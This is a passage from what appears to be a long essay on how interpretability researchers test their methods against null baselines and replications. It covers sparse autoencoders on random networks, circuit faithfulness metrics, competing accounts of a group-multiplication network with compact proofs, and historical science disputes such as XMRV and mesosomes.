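By this point the regress had reappeared in the tests themselves. Researchers wanted a test that would pick out the good maps, but they had no agreed list of good maps to check a test against, so each test could be faulted for disagreeing with another. The dispute was not entirely circular, though, because several of the criticisms don't depend on a particular view of which maps are right. Without such a view, anyone can see that a test should not give speckle the highest score, and can count the black pixels in a digit.

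Yona and Greenfeld, like Binder and colleagues, still accept that a map cannot explain a network it does not depend on. They object to using the test to rank methods or as the only reason for rejecting one. Researchers still use it as a minimum requirement, sometimes with too much confidence. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) introduces an image network with built-in saliency maps, reports that the maps change a lot when the weights are randomized, and takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. But speckle would also change a lot, so the change alone does not support that conclusion.

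### Sparse autoencoders on networks that learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of check on SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They used models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models, and trained SAEs on both the ordinary models and several randomised versions. In one of these versions, every weight was random but each layer's weights kept their original average and spread.

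The team also made a stricter control. A language model first turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a fixed list of numbers called its embedding. In the control, the team kept the trained weights but replaced the embedding with new random numbers every time a token appeared, so repeated words no longer shared an embedding.

The team was testing the usual score for SAE features. A second language model reads passages where a feature is active and writes a description, such as "words about deadlines". A model then sees passages with certain tokens highlighted and uses the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. Guessing would score 0.5 on average. In the largest model the team tested, features from random networks scored about as well as features from the trained one, and only the control stayed near 0.5.

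The similarity was weaker in small models, where the random versions scored relatively low. This may explain why Bricken and colleagues had found that such scores distinguished trained from random networks in a one-layer model. In a study of chess-playing models, SAEs had also done considerably better on trained networks than on random ones.

Heap and colleagues offer two explanations. Text is already sparse, because any one word or topic is absent from most passages, and a random network may preserve this sparsity. Multiplying a sparse sum of directions by a layer's matrix W gives another sparse sum, with each direction d replaced by Wd. Alternatively, random layers may make their inputs sparser. Experiments on small artificial networks gave some support to both explanations, and the team does not say which matters more.

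A random language model still receives real text, and the word "the" produces a recognisable pattern inside it. An SAE that finds a feature for "the" has therefore found something that is there, so the model is not much like a dead salmon. The control comes closer to a true null, and its scores were as they should be.

The team also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens, and the results fit this reading. In random networks, features at every depth mostly responded to one token or a few. In trained networks, the activity spread over more tokens in later layers, as expected if those layers hold more abstract features. The interpretability score did not reflect this difference because a feature for a single word is very easy to describe.

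### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and randomised the SAE. They first ran a calibration on artificial data, in which each sample combined about 20 of 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space. They counted a direction as recovered if its cosine similarity with any item in the SAE's dictionary was above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

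When all the directions were equally common, two leading SAE designs reproduced 67% of the variation in the data but recovered only three of the 3,200 directions. With a more realistic mixture of common and rare directions, they reproduced 71%. One recovered 225 directions (about 7%) and the other 297 (about 9%), nearly all of them among the most common. A third design also did badly, but a fourth, TopK, recovered far more, which shows that the problem was solvable. Heap and colleagues had also seen SAEs recover known features almost perfectly, on smaller artificial data and with well-chosen settings.

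The team trained three versions of an SAE, each with one component random, on real activations from the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3. The first had a dictionary of random directions that never changed. The second could adjust its directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third had random values for the weights that determine when each direction is active. If SAEs owe their scores to learned features, all three should do much worse than an ordinary SAE.

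The headline comparison is 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing, with the partly random versions first. In the probing test, a classifier has to recognise a concept such as a profession or a programming language from one SAE feature. The editing test changes a fact inside the model, so that it places Paris in Japan, say, and checks that the model still thinks Parisians speak French. The fuller results for one design on a middle layer of Gemma look less even:

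| SAE | Variation reproduced | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random activation weights | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 and the 0.73 come from different versions of the partly random SAE. The version with random directions nearly matched the trained SAE at probing but was much worse at editing, while the version kept near random showed the opposite pattern. Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and partly random SAEs across three layers and two designs, with three training runs each. The trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. With only three runs, some of the other differences may be real but too small to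 detect. "Match" is therefore too strong, though the margins are smaller than most users of SAEs would probably have guessed.

The version kept near random is also a doubtful null. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that its directions have practically no chance of lining up with any particular true feature, but they can still learn to align partly with one. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can reach up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have about 0.02. When the team raised the minimum similarity to the starting point from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, the probing score fell from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68. The scores seem fairly, but not completely, insensitive to how much the directions can learn.

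On the other two layers, editing scores hardly differed. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would get about 0.5. Trained SAEs scored between 0.51 and 0.53. On Llama, one of the versions with random directions reproduced none of the variation and did no better than chance at probing, yet it averaged 0.485 on editing.

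### What such failures count against

A bad result on a random baseline could mean that the features are not real, that the score is faulty, or that people have drawn the wrong conclusion from a sound score.

SAEs trained on random networks, which have learned nothing, can get interpretability scores as high as SAEs trained on real ones. So, at least in large models, a high score does not show that an SAE has found something the network learned, though many researchers took it as a sign of that.

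The controls cast less doubt on the interpretability score than on the editing test. The score measures whether a short description predicts when a feature is active, and descriptions of single-word features do predict that. On the editing test, a useless SAE scored nearly as well as a trained one.

Neither study shows that the features of a trained SAE are unreal. Heap and colleagues say they do not claim this, and their findings about abstractness suggest that trained networks do yield something extra. The results of Korznikov and colleagues on artificial data are evidence against the features of only some SAE designs, and the data were generated on the assumption that real activations are sums of independently occurring directions. TopK's advantage on these data did not carry over to real activations, where its partly random versions again performed nearly as well as the fully trained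 one. The artificial data may therefore not be a good guide to which design to trust.

Both teams narrowed their claims in revision, and in both cases the later wording fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues first titled their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which sounds like a criticism of SAEs. The current title is a criticism of the metrics. In February 2026 Korznikov and colleagues wrote that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the conclusion of their revised version, they call the findings "a critique of current evaluation methodology" rather than a verdict on SAEs themselves.

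A defender of SAEs might say that features work in groups and so shouldn't be tested one at a time. Korznikov and colleagues reply that researchers label and manipulate features individually, and would have little reason to do so if only groups were meaningful. They add that even when the classifier could use five features, the trained SAEs beat the best partly random version by only 3% to 8%.

The first reply is persuasive, but the second understates the gap. On a later layer of Gemma, the classifier was right 90% of the time with five features from a trained SAE and 83% with five from the best partly random one, which means error rates of 10% and 17%. In both Gemma layers, the trained SAE's lead over that partly random design was larger with five features than with one, as the defender would predict. Comparisons with random baselines cannot show whether SAEs are good enough for practical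 work.

Null comparisons have begun to spread to other SAE measurements. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* examines whether SAEs trained from different random initializations learn the same dictionary, and compares every score with what random dictionaries would get. SAEs trained with too little compute could seem fully trained because they reconstructed activations well, even though their dictionaries were hardly more alike than random ones.

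### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that all these failures call for a general remedy. Its example is BERT, a language model, with random weights. An analysis of 300 sentences from film reviews, without correction for multiple tests, found internal activity that seemed to track whether a review was positive. The usual correction should remove most of these correlations. But a probe trained on the same random model also did better than guessing, presumably because the words carry the sentiment and random layers do not entirely scramble them. A probe's accuracy should therefore be compared with what a random network would give, which correcting for the number of tests cannot provide.

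The proposal is to treat an explanation as an estimate, like the result of a poll or a clinical trial. A researcher first states three things: which questions about the network the explanation should answer (μ), what kinds of explanation are allowed (E), and how to measure a wrong answer (D). The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average of D(true answer to q, answer that e gives to q), over questions q drawn from μ

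and the best explanation is the one in E with the smallest error. For a circuit, q might be "what does the network output if everything outside this circuit is removed?" The researcher should then report how large the error is, how much the result varies between runs, and whether other explanations do equally well. The paper regards this last problem, non-identifiability, as the deepest, and better statistics would reveal it without curing it.

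The null test becomes an ordinary significance test when the researcher applies the same method to, say, 20 randomised copies of the network. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. Instead of randomising the whole network, she could randomise a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a copy of the network from partway through training. Each choice rules out a different innocent explanation. If researchers had routinely reported such comparisons for SAEs, readers would have known much earlier that a high interpretability score meant little.

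Some researchers prefer to judge explanations by whether they are useful. The paper grants this view some merit but argues that a test of usefulness can also produce spurious findings ("dead salmons") if nobody compares the result with a baseline. It exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses.

This proposal may be open to the same objection as the saliency-map test. Critics of that test disputed whether a random network was a fair comparison, and they could dispute any other null in the same way. A researcher could also choose the three ingredients to favour a preferred explanation. The paper admits this and asks only that researchers state their choices. Doing so would make disputes easier to pursue, because a critic who thinks the null was too easy can run a harder one. For several of the nulls the paper recommends, this takes no retraining and no more computing than running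 the network once.

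## Replication and agreement between methods

How much researchers learn from repeating a study depends on what they change. An exact rerun uses the same program, material and settings, and can catch a mistake in the reported figures but little else. In a replication, another team repeats the study with its own materials and may find that the first team's samples or choices produced the result. Robustness is agreement between methods that are unlikely to share an error.

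Exact reruns are easy in interpretability, and a few papers have appeared alongside replications by invited outsiders. Robustness across methods is much harder, partly because it is difficult to tell which errors two methods share, a problem biologists have also had.

### XMRV

In October 2009 a team including Judy Mikovits, of the Whittemore Peterson Institute in Nevada, reported in *Science* that chronic fatigue syndrome was linked to a virus called XMRV. The team said it had found the virus's DNA in the blood cells of 68 of 101 patients and 8 of 218 healthy people.

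Most other laboratories that looked for the virus did not find it. A British group found no trace of it in 186 patients. Supporters of the original result replied that the critics had chosen different kinds of patients or used less sensitive tests, much as Weber had criticized his rivals' bars. In August 2010, a separate American team reported related mouse viruses in 32 of 37 patients, which looked like confirmation. But XMRV closely resembles viruses that mice carry in their DNA, and traces of mouse material are common in laboratories, so two teams could easily mistake contamination for infection. The second team later withdrew its paper.

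In 2011 nine laboratories, including members of the original team, tested coded blood samples from 15 people in whom earlier tests had found the viruses and 15 healthy donors in whom they had not. They also tested samples to which the organisers had added XMRV. Only two laboratories reported the viruses in any of the 30 people, and they did so about as often for the healthy donors as for the others. Their results for duplicate samples also disagreed. In a larger blinded study in 2012, no laboratory found the virus's genetic material in any of the 147 patients or 146 healthy people. Mikovits co-authored the paper.

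The null results of 2010 had not settled the matter, because supporters could blame the critics' methods. That became much harder after the blinded studies, in which the people who had made the claim ran their own tests and could not tell patients from controls. Other researchers had also traced the virus to the 1990s, when two mouse viruses combined while scientists were growing a human prostate tumour in mice. So the critics, who had failed to reproduce the positive results, could also explain them.

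### Microscopes and mesosomes

The best-known argument for robustness is Hacking's, which concerns the dense bodies that many kinds of microscope show in cells. Ordinary, fluorescence and electron microscopes work by different physical processes, so he thought it would be a preposterous coincidence if they all produced the same false pattern. A critic could object that we know the microscopes are different only from our theories of light and electrons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but argues that Hacking's reasoning survives, because different instruments have different sources of error. It adds that biologists kept believing what they saw through microscopes even after the physicist Ernst Abbe changed the theory of how they work by showing that diffraction, the spreading of light around small objects, was essential.

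The mesosome is a harder case. In the 1950s biologists using electron microscopes began to see folded pockets of membrane inside bacteria. They named these pockets mesosomes and suggested that they helped with cell division or respiration. But the microscopists had usually preserved the bacteria with chemicals first. When others froze the cells quickly instead, they saw far fewer mesosomes or none. By the 1980s most microbiologists had concluded that the chemical preparation created them.

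The historian Nicolas Rasmussen argued in *Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes* (1993) that robustness had not settled whether mesosomes were real. For years, biologists using a variety of preparations had agreed that they were. When results began to conflict, the principle of robustness was too vague to help biologists decide which preparations to trust. In *Defending Robustness* (1994), the philosopher Sylvia Culp replied that the evidence against mesosomes was in the end more robust, because it came from techniques that relied on different assumptions. She called the underlying problem the "data-technique circle", which is much the same as the experimenter's regress.

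Robert Hudson, another philosopher, disagreed with both in *Mesosomes* (1999). He thought the biologists had asked whether each preparation was reliable, for example whether the chemicals themselves disturbed membranes, rather than counting the methods that agreed. If they had counted, he argued, they should have kept believing in mesosomes.

Hudson seems right that counting recipes would have misled the biologists. But this is a weaker objection to robustness than it looks, because ten recipes that all use chemical preservation share a source of error and should count as little more than one. Biologists had to work out what the chemicals did before they could know this, so arguments from robustness depend on some prior knowledge of how each method can fail.

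How much a second tool's agreement should raise confidence in a finding depends on how independent the tools are. The sceptic in the earlier example gives the feature a 20% chance of being real and each tool a 50% chance of being sound. If one tool finds the feature, his belief that it is real rises to about 46%, and if a second, fully independent tool also finds it, his belief rises to about 75%. But if the two tools rely on the same assumption, so that both are sound or both are unsound, and unsound tools always give the same report as each other, the second finding raises his belief only to about 48%.

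### Changing the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which are set by a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in their seed. They trained both on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same eight billion tokens in the same order. Each SAE had about 33,000 dictionary items.

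An SAE lists its features in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair each feature in one SAE with a partner in the other. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the highest average similarity. An SAE has one set of weights that detects each feature and another that writes it back into the activations. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if both sets of weights matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By that standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 features shared only 30%.

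Even with nine SAEs of the smaller kind, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, while longer training increased the overlap. An older SAE design was more stable than TopK, the design that had done best at recovering known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. So the most repeatable design need not be the most accurate, since a method that always made the same mistake would be perfectly repeatable.

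A reader also could not easily spot the unshared features by their descriptions. One of them responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, scoring 0.865 out of 1, yet the closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words, often in foreign languages. On average, though, shared features had better scores.

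Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE offers a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a complete list of the features a model truly uses. A later and much larger study gives some reason for this. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with 16,384 items each. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained something similar:

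reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a feature at cosine similarity 0.7 or more) / 95

The average rate was about 0.75. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and few were in between. This rate is not comparable to the 30% in the Llama comparison, because the 2026 study used a smaller model and dictionary and did not require the detecting weights to match.

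The unstable features mattered less individually. Gerasimov and colleagues compared removing stable features from the SAE's reconstruction with removing four times as many unstable ones, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the unstable features harmed both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far less. Descriptions of unstable features also tended to be shallower. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the descriptions of stable features.

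But taken together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space in every run. Gerasimov and colleagues think that in parts of the space, SAEs trained in different runs describe the same region using different sets of directions, much as two surveyors can correctly map one field with grids at different angles. They reproduced the effect on artificial data. If they are right, an unstable feature is poor evidence that the model uses that particular direction, but the region that such features share may still be real.

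### Changing the metric and other settings

Findings about circuits depend on other choices of method. Researchers usually test a circuit's faithfulness, meaning how well it reproduces the network's behaviour when they remove the rest of the network. In the most studied example, Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 for indirect object identification, the task about Juana and the mango. The circuit alone recovered 87% of the network's preference for the right name over the wrong one.

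Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested the same circuit with small changes in method. They removed either whole components or only the connections between them, and replaced what they removed with either average activations or activations from another prompt. They did this either at every word or only at the words the circuit specified. Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. The version that best matched the original hypothesis scored well over 100%, which means the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the whole network did.

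The score even depended on whether averaging came before or after calculating the percentage. If the full network's preference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 2 on both, averaging first gives (2 + 2)/(4 + 1), or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (50% + 200%)/2, or 125%. Kevin Wang and colleagues had averaged first, and the other order gave substantially higher scores. The averages also hid large differences between prompts, a few of which had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

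Some of these choices amount to different questions about the network. If a researcher replaces activations with zero, the circuit must include the parts that determine that a name should come next. If she uses average activations from similar sentences, these already carry that information, so the circuit only needs the parts that determine which name. Miller and colleagues found that the correct circuit depends on how parts are removed even in networks that Tracr compiles from known programs. An earlier study had rated three automatic methods as imperfect because its answer key was based on setting activations to zero, while the methods swapped in activations from other inputs. With a matching key, all three could recover the circuits perfectly.

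In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) wanted to find out whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model, as the European Union's rules on high-risk AI might require. Mahale varied seven choices at once on the same model and task: the objective used to find the circuit, the way of removing activations, the altered prompts used for comparison, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the analysis plan before the main run.

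One of the seven objectives crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. Just over half of these produced no circuit that met the size rule. The same code summarized each of the remaining 7,561 circuits in a short statement about which layers mattered most and whether the circuit was sparse or widely distributed. Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) described a distributed circuit mainly in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) described a sparse circuit mainly in the late layers.

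The 73.2% exaggerates the disagreement, because many pairs compare circuits of very different sizes. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections and over a quarter had 10,000. A small circuit that lay entirely inside a large one would still count as a different statement, and the two would share only 0.1% of their combined connections. These size differences also make the reported median overlap of 4% hard to interpret. Mahale acknowledges the problem and gives a fairer figure for circuits of equal size, using only statements about layers. On that measure, the answers differed 27.1% of the time, compared with 38.2% for random circuits of the same sizes. The methods therefore agreed more often than random circuits did, though less often than an auditor would want.

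The circuits also behaved differently from one another. Two circuits usually agreed on about 60% of examples, but nearly all of that agreement was expected by chance, given how often each was right. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, and it stayed below 0.05 when Mahale compared circuits of equal size. This disagreement is harder to dismiss than the differences in size, and it counts against the idea that the methods were finding interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

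Agreeing on a single standard would help only a little. Holding the metric constant had the largest effect, reducing disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. Changing the seed, which in this study only selected the prompts, hardly mattered. These results come from one small model and one task, and Miller and colleagues showed that analysts who make different choices are sometimes answering different questions. Mahale's figures are therefore a better measure of how much an analyst's report depends on unstated choices than of how often one of two analysts is wrong.

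### Which tools count as independent

Tools that share a model, data and assumptions can still be independent with respect to a particular error. Comparing two SAEs trained with different seeds is a fair way to check for the effects of random initialization. But both SAEs rely on the assumption that activations are sums of directions, so their agreement isn't evidence for it. Repeating a test on many models, as in a recent test of neuron sparsity on 23 models, guards against the oddities of one model but not against a fault in the test.

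Shared sources of error can be easy to miss. Google DeepMind released a large collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models, and another group found that features in neighbouring layers matched well. Paulo and Belrose then learned from DeepMind that every SAE in the collection had started from the same random seed. They think the matches probably depended on that shared seed.

The scores that researchers use to compare SAEs pose the same problem. SCR and TPP, which did worst in Chanin's audit, both derive from one earlier method, so when both fell during training, their agreement was not independent confirmation that the SAEs were getting worse. Across all the scores that carried a usable signal, Chanin found moderate agreement about very different SAEs, with an average rank correlation of 0.44. For SAEs of similar design, which are the ones researchers usually have to compare, the correlation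 was only 0.08.

A more useful check would rely on something the disputed methods do not assume. Researchers found such a check in one small case, after three teams had given different accounts of the same kind of network.

### Three accounts of one small network

There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one rearrangement after another is always equivalent to a single rearrangement. Mathematicians call this operation multiplication and the whole set a group. The network receives two rearrangements and outputs their product. It has a single layer of neurons, 128 in the early studies, and after enough training it gives the correct product for almost all of the 14,400 possible pairs. Nobody disputed this accuracy, but the teams disagreed about how the network achieves it.

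In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded that the network multiplies matrices, which are square tables of numbers. A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to every rearrangement a so that multiplying the matrices matches multiplying the rearrangements, or ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). A simple representation assigns +1 to any rearrangement made from an even number of swaps and −1 to any made from an odd number. Another uses four-by-four matrices.

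On this account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹)

where c⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal. When c is the right answer, the two matrices cancel to the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace.

The evidence looked strong. Patterns from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's 120 outputs. Of the 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the simple representation, 119 to the four-row one, and 2 were never active. Removing the part of the activations that matched the four-row product ρ(ab) raised the network's error from almost zero to worse than guessing. Replacing the activations with the exact matrix entries reduced the error by 70%.

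In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied the set-up and reached a different conclusion. They found that each neuron's inputs took only a few distinct values, and they explained this with cosets. A coset is a particular kind of set of rearrangements, such as all those that move object 1 to position 5.

The product of two rearrangements belongs to that coset if one of them moves object 1 to some position k and the other moves whatever is at k to position 5. A neuron can check this by adding two inputs. One input gives positions 1 to 5 the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the other gives them the opposite values, so the inputs add up to zero if the two rearrangements use the same k. If the neuron is active, the sum was not zero, and the network can rule out every answer in the coset. With enough such neurons, the network can rule out every wrong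 answer.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on this group and 100 on the rearrangements of six objects, and more than 99% of the neurons showed some concentration on cosets. They then tested the account by changing the signs of the neurons' inputs. Reversing both signs should do no harm, because sums that were zero stay zero, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one sign reduced accuracy to 0%. These neurons output zero for negative sums, so each one misses some non-zero cases. When the team let the neurons respond to negative sums too, the error fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

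Stander and colleagues thought most of the earlier evidence was also consistent with cosets. They proved, for instance, that counting the cosets two rearrangements share can produce outputs that correlate with the matrix traces. They found no sign that the network looked up or multiplied matrices, except for the simple +1 and −1 representation. They thank Chughtai for helpful discussions, and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]."

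So a close replication had reproduced the network's behaviour and much of its internal structure without settling what that structure was for. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a pattern that both teams had missed. Five points can be evenly spaced on a sphere in four dimensions, like the corners of a tetrahedron in three, and the four-row matrices move these points exactly as the rearrangements move the five objects. The network had learned such points, and its neurons used them in pairs.

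For a pair of points b and b′, and a direction a that all the pairs share, the neuron computes

activation = the positive part of [b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′]

where x and y are the two rearrangements in the question, and the dot multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The matrices explain why Chughtai and colleagues saw representations. But each matrix only moves a point to one of the other points, so each half of the formula can take no more than five values, which explains the cosets. Both teams had described the neurons correctly, but neither had worked out how they combine to give the answer.

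The new account also explained a puzzling result in Chughtai and colleagues' data. The group has two four-row representations, and networks learned one far more often than the other. Wu and colleagues showed that the one learned more often needs a set of only five points, and therefore 25 neurons to cover every pair, while the other needs ten points and 100 neurons. They had not designed the account to explain this difference, so the result counts in its favour.

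### Compact proofs

Wu and colleagues had reason to distrust more interventions as a test of their account. They had repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and got similar results. They therefore used compact proofs, a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is, even without understanding it, by trying every input. A researcher who understands the network should be able to prove nearly as much with less work, just as someone who knows that a shape is symmetrical needs to measure only half of it.

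For the group networks, the proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Use the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. For each question, calculate how far the right answer leads the runner-up in the idealised network.
3. Calculate the most by which the real network could reduce that lead.
4. Count the questions on which the lead is larger than the possible reduction. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

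The network's accuracy is guaranteed to be at least the share of such questions. A bad explanation produces an idealised network unlike the real one, which makes the possible reduction large and the guarantee weak, but a bad explanation cannot make the guarantee false. People who disagree about the explanation can therefore accept the same test, which the experimenter's regress usually prevents.

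Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Trying every input took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The proof based on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% on accuracy for every network. The proof based on the new account took 0.75 seconds and gave an average lower bound of 50.4%. The bound was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for the rest.

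The team inspected the failures and found that many did not fit its explanation. In some networks, the direction *a* differed from neuron to neuron, and others lacked some of the pairs. Among the 55 networks without these defects, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The proofs had exposed gaps in the explanation, even though all 100 networks showed the patterns that the two earlier teams had reported.

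A low guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, although a high one is strong evidence for it. Wu and colleagues say that the coset account made real progress, and that they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning it into a proof. They also wrote the proofs for the rival account as well as their own, so a defender of cosets could respond by writing a better proof of the coset account.

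Compact proofs also quantify the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity that Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations to balance, measuring accuracy by how tight the guarantee is and simplicity by how much computation it takes to check the proof.

The case was favourable in other ways too. The teams could train as many networks as they liked and test them on every possible question, and they knew the right answer to each. Mathematicians had already studied the group thoroughly. The two earlier accounts also turned out to be largely compatible, which nobody could have counted on.

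Evidence from Gross and colleagues suggests that scaling up will be difficult. They studied 151 tiny transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, and wrote proofs with 102 different strategies. The networks work by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. Trying every input took about 140 trillion operations and gave the true accuracy of 99.9%. A proof that used some of the explanation of how the networks work needed about 34 million operations and guaranteed at least 95.3% accuracy. Using more of the explanation reduced the number of operations to about 2 million, but lowered the guarantee to 70.2%.

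"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" attributes weak guarantees to "structureless errors", small differences between the real network and the explanation that look like noise. Since nobody knows how these errors combine, a proof has to assume the worst case. The errors may nearly cancel in practice, but their worst-case total grows with each component and can soon make the guarantee useless. The paper tested one-layer transformers, while large language models have dozens of layers.

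A proof of accuracy also needs an exact definition of the right answer, and nobody has one for most of the tasks people give language models. Researchers might instead prove something narrower about one component, such as that it always copies a name it attends to. That proof would be useful in a dispute about the component if both sides agreed that this property was the one in dispute.

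## Rebuttals, replies and appendices

The three teams that studied the group network answered one another in full-length papers, each with new experiments. Most disputes in interpretability are less orderly. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which don't publish letters, so a critic who finds a fault in a published paper has to decide where to raise it. The choice affects who reads the criticism, whether anyone checks it, and whether the original authors feel they have to answer.

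### Places to argue

Critics who write a reply paper can run new experiments and so can settle whether a result holds up, but they may struggle to publish the reply. *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes reviewers who did not care about the work being criticized, and a few who had connections to it.

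A forum post is much quicker. Many interpretability researchers post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers can comment. A comment thread works well for questions that an author can answer in a few sentences, such as what a claim was meant to cover, but less well when the answer would take a week of computing. Authors have no duty to reply, and their silence is hard to interpret. They may think the critic is right, or obviously wrong, or they may never have seen the post. Physicists also left Weber's 1976 defence unanswered, and Franklin could only infer why.

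ICLR, a large conference, lets anyone comment publicly on papers under review. Schaeffer and colleagues think few people see these comments and that they have little influence. Schaeffer once used such a comment to argue that a submission had suppressed evidence against its own claims. The official handling the submission rejected it, but others overruled that decision and the conference gave the paper a special distinction. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that each of their anecdotes probably has two sides.

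Authors also answer critics, real or expected, in the footnotes and appendices of their own papers. An appendix suits checks that are too long for the main text, but authors also tend to put awkward concessions there, where many readers will miss them.

The online journal Distill tried publishing debate about research alongside the research itself. In 2019 it published comments on a paper about why tiny changes to a picture can fool an image classifier, with the original authors' replies. The paper attributed the errors to real patterns in the data that people cannot see. One comment, "Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too", has only 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. That is weak evidence that people ignored it, since readers can accept a criticism without citing it.

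Distill stopped publishing in 2021. Chris Olah, one of its founders, took the practice to the Transformer Circuits Thread, the website where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a study of how small networks represent more features than they have neurons, ended with comments from invited researchers at other organisations, some of whom had repeated its experiments. Replications like these can show that a result does not depend on one team's code. But the authors choose the commentators and are unlikely to choose their harshest critics. Physics Today used a tougher version of the format when it printed an attack on Weber together with his reply.

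The Thread also carries short notes on unfinished work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) asked readers to treat the results "like those of a colleague sharing some thoughts" at a lab meeting, and the updates for May and June 2026 repeat the request in the same words. The comparison is fair for findings like one in the May update, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), which describes two features that both seemed to stand for the colour green. Suppressing one changed a model's answer about the colour of grass from green to red, while suppressing the other did nothing.

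The team found it could often tell such features apart by which later features they connect to. To test this, it asked a language model to pick the feature that mattered from groups of three to five. On a scale where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the model scored 0.457 when it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, and 0.381 when it also saw the connections. The test used only ten groups. Readers who later see the result cited may not know how seriously to take it, unlike a colleague who heard these details at a lab meeting.

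### Is attention an explanation?

In a network that processes text, attention gives each word a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network computes its answer from the weighted average of its internal representations of the words. If it classifies a film review as negative and gives "waste" the largest weight, people naturally conclude that "waste" was the reason.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention gives a faithful explanation, meaning one that shows why the model made its prediction. They used networks that read a text word by word in both directions. They reasoned that if attention is faithful, the attention weights should roughly agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction.

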